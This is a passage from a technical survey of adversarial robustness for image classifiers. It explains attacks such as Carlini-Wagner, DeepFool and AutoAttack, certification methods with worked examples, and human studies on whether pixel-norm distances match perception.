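The loss is now low when the classifier outputs t. A large c keeps the change small but may not change the label, so they searched for the c that gave the closest successful example. They used L-BFGS for the minimisation, a general-purpose algorithm that estimates curvature from earlier gradients. It was slow, and Goodfellow's group proposed the one-step method partly to make adversarial training practical.

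Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty idea and looked for a better second term. Their objective is

‖Δ‖ + c · max( largest other score − score of t, 0 ),

with the squared length in the L2 version. The scores are logits, the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Once t has the highest score, the second term is zero and only the distance is left to reduce. They compared seven candidates for this term and found a factor of three between the best and the worst in the quality of the results. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the most common choice until then, came last. Terms that use probabilities can fail because the target's probability barely changes near the original image. The search then needs an enormous c to get moving (about a million on average for one candidate), and further along that c drowns out the distance term.

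Carlini and Wagner also wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised over w. They rounded the result to the 256 levels of a real image file, because their perturbations were small enough for rounding to undo them. Counting changed pixels gives no useful gradient, so their L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly and freezes some of the least important pixels each time. The attacks take a lot of computation. The comparison used 20 rounds of search for c, with 10,000 gradient steps in each. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's output probabilities, had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded against it on every image.

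Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had used a faster method that repeats the linear calculation from the example above. At the current image, DeepFool approximates each class's score by a linear function, finds the nearest class boundary under that approximation, and moves the image to it. It repeats this until the label changes, then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

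With one input and two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method. Suppose the score is x² − 2 and the search starts at x = 3, where the score is 7 and the slope is 6. The first step goes to 3 − 7/6 ≈ 1.83. The next two go to 1.46 and 1.415, close to the boundary at √2 ≈ 1.414. With many inputs, the steps may move towards a boundary that isn't the nearest, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

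On an MNIST network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the image's L2 length, compared with 25% for L-BFGS. DeepFool was also faster, taking 110 milliseconds compared with more than four seconds for L-BFGS. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19%, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The GoogLeNet comparison somewhat favors DeepFool because it uses L2 to measure the fast gradient sign method, which was designed for L-infinity.

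### AutoAttack and current practice

By 2020 the main difficulty was weak testing. A defence looks robust if the attack against it is badly tuned, and many defences with high reported robust accuracy later proved far less robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and part to the cross-entropy loss.

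PGD with cross-entropy loss can fail when a network's logits are very large. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every label the same but makes the probability of the top class almost exactly 1. The computed gradient then rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the gap between the top two logits by the gap between the first and the third. For logits of 10, 8 and 2 this ratio is 2/8, and multiplying them by 1,000 doesn't change it. On one CIFAR-10 defence, an attack with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the same kind of attack with a targeted version of the new loss reduced it to 41.16%.

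Their test suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with the new loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients.

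An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks matters because three of the four fail badly on some model. The exception is Auto-PGD with the new loss, which was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack. On one defence, accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under two of the other attacks.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. In the worst case, on MNIST, accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the group's conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for its own model, though it generalised poorly to the others.

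AutoAttack became a standard largely because it needs no tuning, which makes results from different groups comparable. The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted it and covered more than 120 defences by the time *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) appeared. That paper used a program to assemble the combination of attacks instead of fixing it by hand.

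The fast gradient sign method, L-BFGS and DeepFool are now mostly of historical interest, though later attacks use their ideas. AutoAttack is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and runs it at several L-infinity radii on 1,024 validation images. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimal test, and the checklist that the 2026 paper follows also calls for adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence.

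### Why some perturbations look like noise and others like objects

The norm determines how an attack spreads its change over the picture. A one-step L-infinity attack moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, empty background included, and tends to leave an even grain. L2 puts more of the change where the gradient is steep. L1 and L0 attacks change a few pixels a great deal, which shows up as specks. (A real pixel soon reaches 0 or 1, so an L1 attacker then has to move on to the next most influential one.)

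The pattern's appearance depends on the model's gradient. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Attacks on the ordinary networks produced images that looked like noisy copies of the original. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks followed visible features such as edges, and large perturbations often produced images that people could take for members of another class.

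Logistic regression suggests why attacks on adversarially trained models change features that people use. Goodfellow's group showed that the worst L-infinity perturbation of size ε lowers the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A pixel with a weight of size w therefore lets the attack lower the score by εw. Suppose ε is 0.25, and one background pixel is on average 0.05 above its midpoint for one class and 0.05 below it for the other. The pixel adds 0.05w to the correct class's score on average, but the attack can subtract 0.25w, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. A stroke pixel that differs by 0.4 either way adds more than the attack can subtract, so it keeps its weight. In ordinary training, both pixels help to separate the classes. An attacker facing the adversarially trained model gains little from changing the background and has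 to change the strokes, which people also read.

Deep networks have no such exact formula, but several results support the same conclusion. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same class-like images with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training networks directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the networks became significantly more robust.

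This evidence calls for some caution because much of it consists of pictures that researchers chose to display. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, makes this point and notes that the radius in its own illustration is much larger than the one used in training. A recognisable bird at a huge radius doesn't show that attacks can change what people see within the usual limit, but Bartoldson and colleagues found cases where they do. They ran AutoAttack on their most robust CIFAR-10 network at the standard radius of 8/255, and people shown one of the resulting images, originally of a horse, no longer agreed that it was a horse.

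## What do upper and lower bounds on perturbation size tell us?

Minimum-distance attacks search for the smallest change to an input x that alters the model's answer. Let ρ(x) be the size of this minimal adversarial perturbation.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call this size the minimum adversarial distortion and define upper and lower bounds on it. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, because the smallest perturbation can't be larger than the one the attack found. A lower bound is a size below which no perturbation changes the answer. A failed attack doesn't provide one, because even after a million attempts nearly every point in the ball remains untested. A lower bound needs a proof that covers the whole ball, and such a proof is called a certificate.

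The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so accuracy under attack is never lower than true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate at the chosen radius. It never exceeds true robust accuracy, because certification can fail for inputs on which the model is robust. *LiST* (2026) describes the two figures as a bracket around the true one. For a single model, norm and radius, the width of the bracket shows how much remains unknown about the model's robust accuracy, but not whether the images in the ball have kept their true labels.

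### A network with two hidden units

A hidden unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. A common choice is relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units that both compute relu(x), and the output

score = 1 − relu(x) + 0.5 relu(x).

The network classifies an input as "positive" when its score is above zero. At x = 1 the score is 0.5. The two relu terms add up to −0.5 relu(x), so the score falls to zero at x = 2, and every input below that is classified as "positive". Therefore ρ(1) is 1. An attack that overshoots to x = 2.2, where the score is −0.1, gives an upper bound of 1.2.

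Interval bound propagation gives a lower bound without any search. It passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. Give each input the range from x − r to x + r.
2. Find the lowest possible value of each weighted sum by using the bottom of a range where the weight is positive and the top where it is negative. Do the opposite for the highest value.
3. Apply relu to both ends of the resulting range.
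4. Repeat this for every layer. If even the worst possible output gives the original answer, the radius r is certified.

In the example, for r up to 1, both hidden units range from 1 − r to 1 + r. The lowest score these ranges allow is 1 − (1 + r) + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 − 1.5r. This is positive when r is below 1/3, so the method certifies radii up to 1/3, a third of the true distance.

The method loses the rest because it sets the first unit to 1 + r and the second to 1 − r, although the two units are always equal. If we write the same function with one hidden unit, as 1 − 0.5 relu(x), the lowest score becomes 0.5 − 0.5r and the method certifies radii up to 1. The certified radius therefore depends on the network's structure as well as the function it computes. In a deep network, impossible combinations of unit values accumulate from layer to layer, and interval bounds usually work well only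 if training has kept the ranges narrow.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver searches only combinations that can occur. Each relu is linear on either side of zero, so once the solver fixes which units are on and off, the whole network is linear. For L-infinity, finding the nearest input with a different answer is then a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The example has four on-off patterns. With both units on, the score is 1 − 0.5x, and the nearest change of answer is at x = 2. With both off, the score is always 1. The two mixed patterns are possible only at x = 0, where the score is also 1. The solver therefore returns exactly 1.

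The difficulty is that 300 hidden units have 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. Solvers avoid trying most of them. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, lets some units temporarily violate the relu rule while it adjusts the values. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repeated attempts to fix the violation fail.

Mixed-integer programming instead gives each unit a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. Suppose the unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The solver can then replace h = relu(z) with four linear conditions:

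h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. Interval bounds can supply l and u. If they show that z never changes sign, the unit doesn't need a switch.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method, including these two, can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Weng and colleagues considered exact methods plausible only for very small networks, and eight years later Brau and colleagues still rule them out for near-real-time use on networks of interesting size. Many recent verifiers solve an easier problem, for example by replacing the set of possible outputs with a larger convex set. The distance they certify is still valid but may be smaller than the true distance.

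Verifiers usually give a yes-or-no result for one radius at a time, but a binary search over radii can use those results to estimate the distance. With starting bounds of 1/3 and 1.2, ten calls to an exact verifier would locate ρ(1) to within 0.001.

### Certificates from slopes

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than Ld, so a score of 0.5 can't reach zero until the input has moved at least 0.5/L. In the example, the steepest slope is 0.5, so L = 0.5 and this certificate is 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is exact.

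*LiST* notes that computing the exact constant is also NP-hard for a deep network. An easily computed substitute is the product of the layers' constants. The first layer of the example sends x to the pair (x, x), which stretches distances by √2. ReLU never stretches distances, and the output weights, −1 and 0.5, have length √1.25. The product is about 1.58, so the certificate shrinks to 0.5/1.58 ≈ 0.32.

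With several classes, the certificate depends on the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. Brau and colleagues give the L2 version as

certified radius = margin / (√2 L).

The √2 appears because the top score can fall while the runner-up rises. Multiplying layer constants usually makes L far too large. When *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) estimated L only in the region around each test input, the average certified radius was 6.14 times as large as with a trivial bound.

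Another approach is to build the network only from layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. One ordinary evaluation then produces both the answer and its certificate. Training still has to create large margins between the top two scores, since certifying an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, takes a margin of 0.2. Brau and colleagues warn that if training ignores these margins, the certificates may be correct but too close to zero to be useful.

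### Certificates from noise

Randomised smoothing doesn't need to know anything about the network's internals. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original model on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the next. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the new classifier's answer can't change within an L2 radius of

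R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Practitioners often replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 when p_A is 90% and 0.58 when p_A is 99%.

With σ = 0.5 in the example network, noise added to x = 1 leaves the input below 2 in about 97.7% of draws. This corresponds to 2 standard deviations, so R = 0.5 × 2 = 1. The proof assumes the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. The example network has only one input, so its boundary fits this case and the formula is exact. A curved boundary may be further away than R.

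In practice, nobody knows p_A exactly, so the certifier counts the classifier's votes on a finite number of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. With the chance of error set at 0.1%, R is at most 3.2σ even if all 10,000 copies agree, and using 100,000 copies raises this only to 3.8σ. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, whose answers may differ from those of the original model.

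### CLEVER is an estimate

Weng and colleagues wanted to estimate the robustness of networks too large for the certificates of the time. The Lipschitz constant of the margin within a ball is the largest gradient norm in that ball. To estimate it, they measured gradients at random points and applied extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the largest possible value from a sample. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives the CLEVER score, which they cap at the radius of the ball because the samples contain no information about gradients outside it. They computed the score for ImageNet networks such as ResNet and Inception-v3, and the results agreed well with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed.

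A CLEVER score can nevertheless be larger than ρ(x). Suppose the example's score takes an extra drop of 1 between x = 1.5 and x = 1.501. The answer changes just after 1.5, so ρ(1) is about 0.5. A random point between 0 and 2 has one chance in 2,000 of landing on the steep stretch, and a thousand random points all miss it about 61% of the time. When they all miss, every measured slope is 0.5 and the CLEVER score is 1, about twice the true distance.

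Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that CLEVER overestimates the necessary perturbation when a model masks its useful gradients, which also makes gradient attacks fail. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the score avoids saturated probabilities by using logits, and that sampling many points is likely to reach beyond a masked region. This is a fair defence of an estimate, but a certificate needs a guarantee. The paper also concedes that layers without a usable gradient, such as one that rounds pixel values, remained a concern.

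### When the true label changes first

None of these calculations uses the true label. Suppose that in the example the true label is positive below 1.8 and negative at or above it. The label-changing distance at x = 1 is then 0.8, while ρ(1) is still 1.

| Input | Model's answer | True label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | positive | positive | correct |
| 1.8 up to 2 | positive | negative | invariance error |
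| 2 and above | negative | negative | correct |

The attack found the point 2.2, where the model's prediction is correct, though the usual definition counts that point as an adversarial example at any radius of 1.2 or more. A better attack that stopped at 2 would also have found a correct prediction. All of the model's errors lie between 1.8 and 2, where its answer hasn't changed, so a search for changed answers can't find them.

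The weak certificate of 1/3 covers only inputs where "positive" is the right answer. The exact certificate covers every input up to 2, including those from 1.8 onwards, where it guarantees that the model's answer is wrong. Both certificates are valid, but in this case the larger one is no evidence of a better classifier. If the true label changed at 2.5 instead, the model's answer at 2.2 would be wrong, but every bound on ρ(1) would be the same.

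Brau and colleagues say that a certificate shows a prediction to be stable rather than correct. They are concerned about a model that is already wrong at x and stays wrong throughout the ball. Certified accuracy excludes that case by counting only inputs that the model classifies correctly, but it checks the label only at the centre of the ball. An error like the one at 1.9 therefore counts in the model's favour, and people do disagree with a certified MNIST model on images inside its certified radius.

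### Bounds on the label-changing distance

To tell these cases apart, we also need bounds on the label-changing distance ε*(x). Upper bounds are easy to find. If another image in the dataset has a different label and lies at distance D from x, then ε*(x) is at most D. An edit of x that people assign to a different class usually gives a much tighter bound.

Tramèr and colleagues produced such edits for MNIST. Their program looks for the closest image of another class, after small rotations and shifts that don't affect its label. They also made some edits by hand. They counted an edit as successful if more than 70% of a panel agreed on a new label.

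| L-infinity limit | Automated edits that people relabelled | Manual edits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A failed edit proves nothing, since a better one may exist. The jump from 37% to 88% shows how many the program missed.

No method certifies a lower bound on ε*(x) for real images. Interval bounds and exact solvers need the weights of the function they analyse, and Lipschitz certificates need a limit on its slope. We have neither for human judgement. Randomised smoothing needs only the function's outputs, so in principle we could apply it by asking people to label noisy copies of an image. That might take 100,000 labels for one image. The certificate would also cover the majority vote over noisy copies, which could differ from what people say about the image itself.

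If a relabelled edit lies within the model's certified radius, it proves an invariance error, because the edit changed the true label but can't have changed the model's answer. But to prove a sensitivity error from distances alone, we would need a lower bound on ε*(x). Without one, someone has to look at the attacked image to check that its true label hasn't changed.

### What class separation shows

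The L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label looks like the missing lower bound. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed it in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet classes). The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

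| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, the distance between classes is at least three times the attack radius.

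Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that some classifier then labels every example correctly and gives the same label to every point less than r away. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other, so after a move shorter than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest. They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on such data, and that the loss of accuracy seen in practice comes from current training methods.

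The theorem shows that a classifier can meet the usual requirement, but not that the requirement matches the oracle. Suppose the dataset contains a positive example at 1 on the number line and a negative one at 5. They are 4 apart, so r is 2, and the classifier from the proof puts its boundary at 3. It answers "positive" within 2 of the first example, as the theorem guarantees. But if the true label changes at 1.8, the classifier is wrong from 1.8 to 3.

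The same gap appears in real data. MNIST's separation of 0.737 would allow a radius of almost 0.37, yet people relabelled about a quarter of the manual edits at 0.3. CIFAR-10's separation of 0.212 would allow a radius of about 27/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their original labels. The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker, because an image that no longer looks like a horse may not look like any other class either.

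Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distributions. They argue that if closer pairs exist, they are rare enough to be absent from the test set. That is a good reason to expect high accuracy on ordinary test images, but an attacker can construct rare images. Adding images to a dataset can reduce its smallest distance but never increase it. The separation is an upper bound on ε*(x) for the two images in the closest pair, but it is not a lower bound for any image.

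### The best results in 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues reported the strongest result in 2024, with 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists their model first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the best results among Lipschitz certificates. Its network mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting parts of the image representation sideways, which preserves distances exactly. It contains no convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use. The largest versions have 512 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and two billion for ImageNet.

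| Work | Type of result | Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | under AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 74% |
| Hu and colleagues | certified | CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | certified | CIFAR-10 | L2, 72/255 | 68.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | certified | CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 55.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | certified | ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 41.2% |
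| Hu and colleagues | certified | ImageNet | L2, 1 | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 model's training data also included images from a generative model. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius, and ordinary accuracy was much lower at the larger radius (41.0%) than at the smaller one (57.0%). These certificates don't yet extend to the transformers behind most large AI systems. Attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii.

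Randomised smoothing remains the stronger method on ImageNet if its small chance of error is acceptable. In 2022 a group led by Nicholas Carlini used it to certify 71% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports about 84 to 85% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5, using a faster version run on two small computers.

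Figures for different norms are hard to compare, but an L2 certificate implies a smaller L-infinity one. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the L-infinity certificates obtained by applying this conversion to randomised smoothing as state of the art. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by ε gives a perturbation with an L2 length of √3072 ε, or about 55ε. The L2 radius of 108/255 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 2/255, a quarter of the radius in the AutoAttack result. But the L2 radius allows a single value to change by 108/255 if the others stay fixed, while the L-infinity limit in the AutoAttack result is 8/255. The 55.8% and the 74% come from different models and different sets of perturbations, so the gap between them doesn't measure how loose the certificates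 are.

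## Do small pixel distances match what people see?

A distance limit can fail as a proxy by excluding images that people would treat as the same as the original, or by admitting images that they wouldn't. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, describe these failures in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A small distance is necessary for similarity if every image similar to the original image x lies within ε of it, and sufficient if every image within ε of x is similar to it. If a small distance isn't necessary, a model can pass a robustness test and still be open to attacks that the test didn't include. If it isn't sufficient, the test includes images for which the original label may be wrong.

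The answer depends on what "similar" means. Sharif and colleagues asked people to label altered images and checked whether their answers matched the original labels, which tests whether the content is still recognizable. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked people to stop at the first change they could see, which is a much stricter test.

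### Similar images that are far apart

If an MNIST image shows a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, on a black background, moving the stroke one pixel to the right changes 20 pixels on its left edge from 1 to 0 and 20 on its right edge from 0 to 1. The L0 distance is 40, the L2 distance is √40 ≈ 6.3, and the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. The 20-pixel change that turned a 3 into a 5 has an L2 length of at most 4.5. Under all three norms, the harmless shift is at least as large as the change of digit.

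In examples given by Sharif and colleagues, slight rotations and translations of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs produce images at least 15.83 from the originals in L2 and at least 0.87 in L-infinity. Changing each of a photograph's 3,072 values by 0.29 would give about the same L2 distance. The L-infinity distance of 0.87 is about 28 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

Raising the radius to cover such images doesn't work. A grey square with every pixel value at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every image in L-infinity distance. With a radius of 0.87, the usual definition would require a classifier to label that square both a horse and a ship, because it is within the radius of images of each.

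Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how often classifiers fail on rotated and shifted images. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts. The researchers tried 31 angles and five values for each shift, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier got it right under all 775 combinations.

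| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | One random combination | All 775 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, against L-infinity attacks | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, against L-infinity attacks | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |

Adversarial training within an L-infinity limit gave the CIFAR-10 network almost no protection, and the MNIST network did far worse with it than without it. Lost corners don't explain the failures, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell from 91.81% to 6.55% when Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to keep the whole picture in the frame. A 30-degree tilt is easy to see, though, so their results concern visible changes that presumably keep the label. They didn't test these images on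 people.

Training on the transformations themselves works much better. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random combinations for each training image and trained on the worst one. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy on the full grid to about 70%. Taking a vote over several random transformations of the test image raised accuracy further, to about 82%.

This repair helps only against changes that someone has thought to include. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) used smaller rotations, up to 7.5 degrees, and found that networks resisted only the kinds of change used in their training. They also prove, under mild assumptions about the image, that combining an L-infinity perturbation with a small displacement of pixels can produce images that neither can produce alone.

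### Different images that are close together

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one for each norm, in which people labelled small pictures. Each participant saw one of three sets: unaltered images, attacked images meant to look like the originals, or attacked images at a similar distance meant to look different. The results below come from the fuller July version of the paper, in which the three studies had 201, 99 and 99 participants. Those add up to 399, although the abstract for a June 2018 workshop put the total at 299.

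| Norm and images | Distance from the original | Unaltered | Should look the same | Should look different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages give how often people chose the original label.

For the digits, the second set came from JSMA, an attack that changes a small number of influential pixels. It succeeded on 68 of 75 images. For the third set, a member of the team edited the digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output, trying to make both the network and a person misread each digit with as few pixel changes as possible. These edits changed about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, slightly fewer than JSMA did. In a majority vote of the people who viewed them, none of these hand-edited images kept its original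 label. These viewers were nearly as confident in their answers (4.19 on average) as those who saw the unaltered digits (4.47).

These people evidently saw a different digit, so wherever the network's new answer agreed with theirs, the supposedly successful attack had caused no mistake.

For the photographs, the researchers guided the attack with structural similarity (SSIM), a score from image-quality research. SSIM compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows, and equals 1 when the images are identical. The researchers kept the L2 distance from the originals at exactly 6 while raising SSIM for one set and lowering it for the other. People labelled the high-SSIM set almost as accurately as the unaltered photographs, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the low-SSIM set, their accuracy fell to 57%. Because the L2 distance is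 the same for both sets, no L2 limit can include one and exclude the other.

It is less clear what people saw in the photographs they mislabelled. Average confidence fell to 2.97 in the L2 study and 3.04 in the L-infinity study, far below 4.19 for the edited digits. Many of these photographs had probably become hard to recognise without turning into anything else. In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, their true label may be ⊥, so they would not be invariance adversarial examples.

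The limits for the photographs were also generous. Sharif and colleagues found no published upper bound for an imperceptible L2 change, so they chose 6, about 14 times the largest CIFAR-10 radius that Hu and colleagues certified (108/255). Their L-infinity limit of 0.1, about three times 8/255, follows Goodfellow's group, who had applied it to rescaled images. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might be enough to keep images similar, but point out that attacks might then find no adversarial examples. The digit study is stronger evidence because the hand edits were no larger than the changes an existing attack made. For photographs at 8/255, the evidence comes from people who relabelled attacked CIFAR-10 images, such as the horse from Bartoldson and colleagues.

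### Structural similarity and combined measures

SSIM separated the two sets of photographs very well, but Sharif and colleagues show that, as a replacement for the norm, it fails in both directions too. One slightly transformed image had an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original. Swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig left the score at 0.95, probably because a face fills only part of the picture and all the windows outside it still match. Uniform noise, which changes nobody's identity, lowered the score further, to 0.87.

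Combining several measures fixes only one of the two failures at a time. If an image has to pass two tests, fewer dissimilar images are accepted, but a similar image that wrongly fails one test is still rejected. If passing either test is enough, that similar image is accepted, but so is every dissimilar image that passes at least one. Setting a separate limit for each image could help, but Sharif and colleagues know of no automatic way to do it, and without one a person might have to judge every image.

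### The first change that people notice

Sen and colleagues designed an experiment that doesn't require choosing a radius. Participants saw a 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, macaw or cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change to it one step at a time. They submitted the image when it first looked different from the original. This point is the just noticeable difference along one direction of change. If a distance measure matched perception, it would give the same value at this point for every direction.

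Each photograph had ten directions. In eight of them, a group of values all moved by the same amount a, up to 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. The groups contained one value, 288 values, 30,603 values or all 268,203, and they differed in colour and in shape (scattered dots, a central box or the area around the eyes). The other two directions came from the fast gradient sign method and PGD. To catch people who weren't paying attention, the researchers added four trials in which the picture suddenly became noisy at step 20. They kept the 42 of 68 participants who stopped within two steps of that point in all four trials.

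*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, has the cleanest comparison. It changes 288 red values in the cat photograph in two ways, either scattered at random or around the eyes. Changing s values by a each gives a p-norm of a · s^(1/p), so with s fixed at 288, the two changes have the same p-norm for every p whenever a is the same. If p-norms matched what people see, people would notice both changes at the same a. The median a at which participants noticed the change was 62 for the scattered dots and 37 for the eyes. At a = 50, a typical participant would notice the change around the eyes and miss the dots, even though both images are equally far from the original under every p-norm.

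The panda photograph gave two similar results:

- Changes to 288 red values became noticeable at a median of 57.5. When the 288 values were instead all three colour channels of 96 pixels, the median was 31.
- A change to a large central box became noticeable at 6, but a change to the whole picture, box included, took 9.5. At the same a, the change to the whole picture is at least as large under every norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box stands out against the black and white fur.

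### Comparing the measures

Sen and colleagues quantified the mismatch by taking the distance at the just noticeable difference for each direction and dividing the largest by the smallest. A measure that matched perception would have a ratio of 1.

They also tested three measures that are not pixel norms. The first was earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one image into the other when both are treated as histograms. Work here is the amount moved times the distance it moves. The second was 1 − SSIM, which is zero for identical images. The third was the distance between the images' 2,048 features in the last hidden layer of the image classifier Inception V3.

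| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features, L2 | 512 | 683 | 381 |

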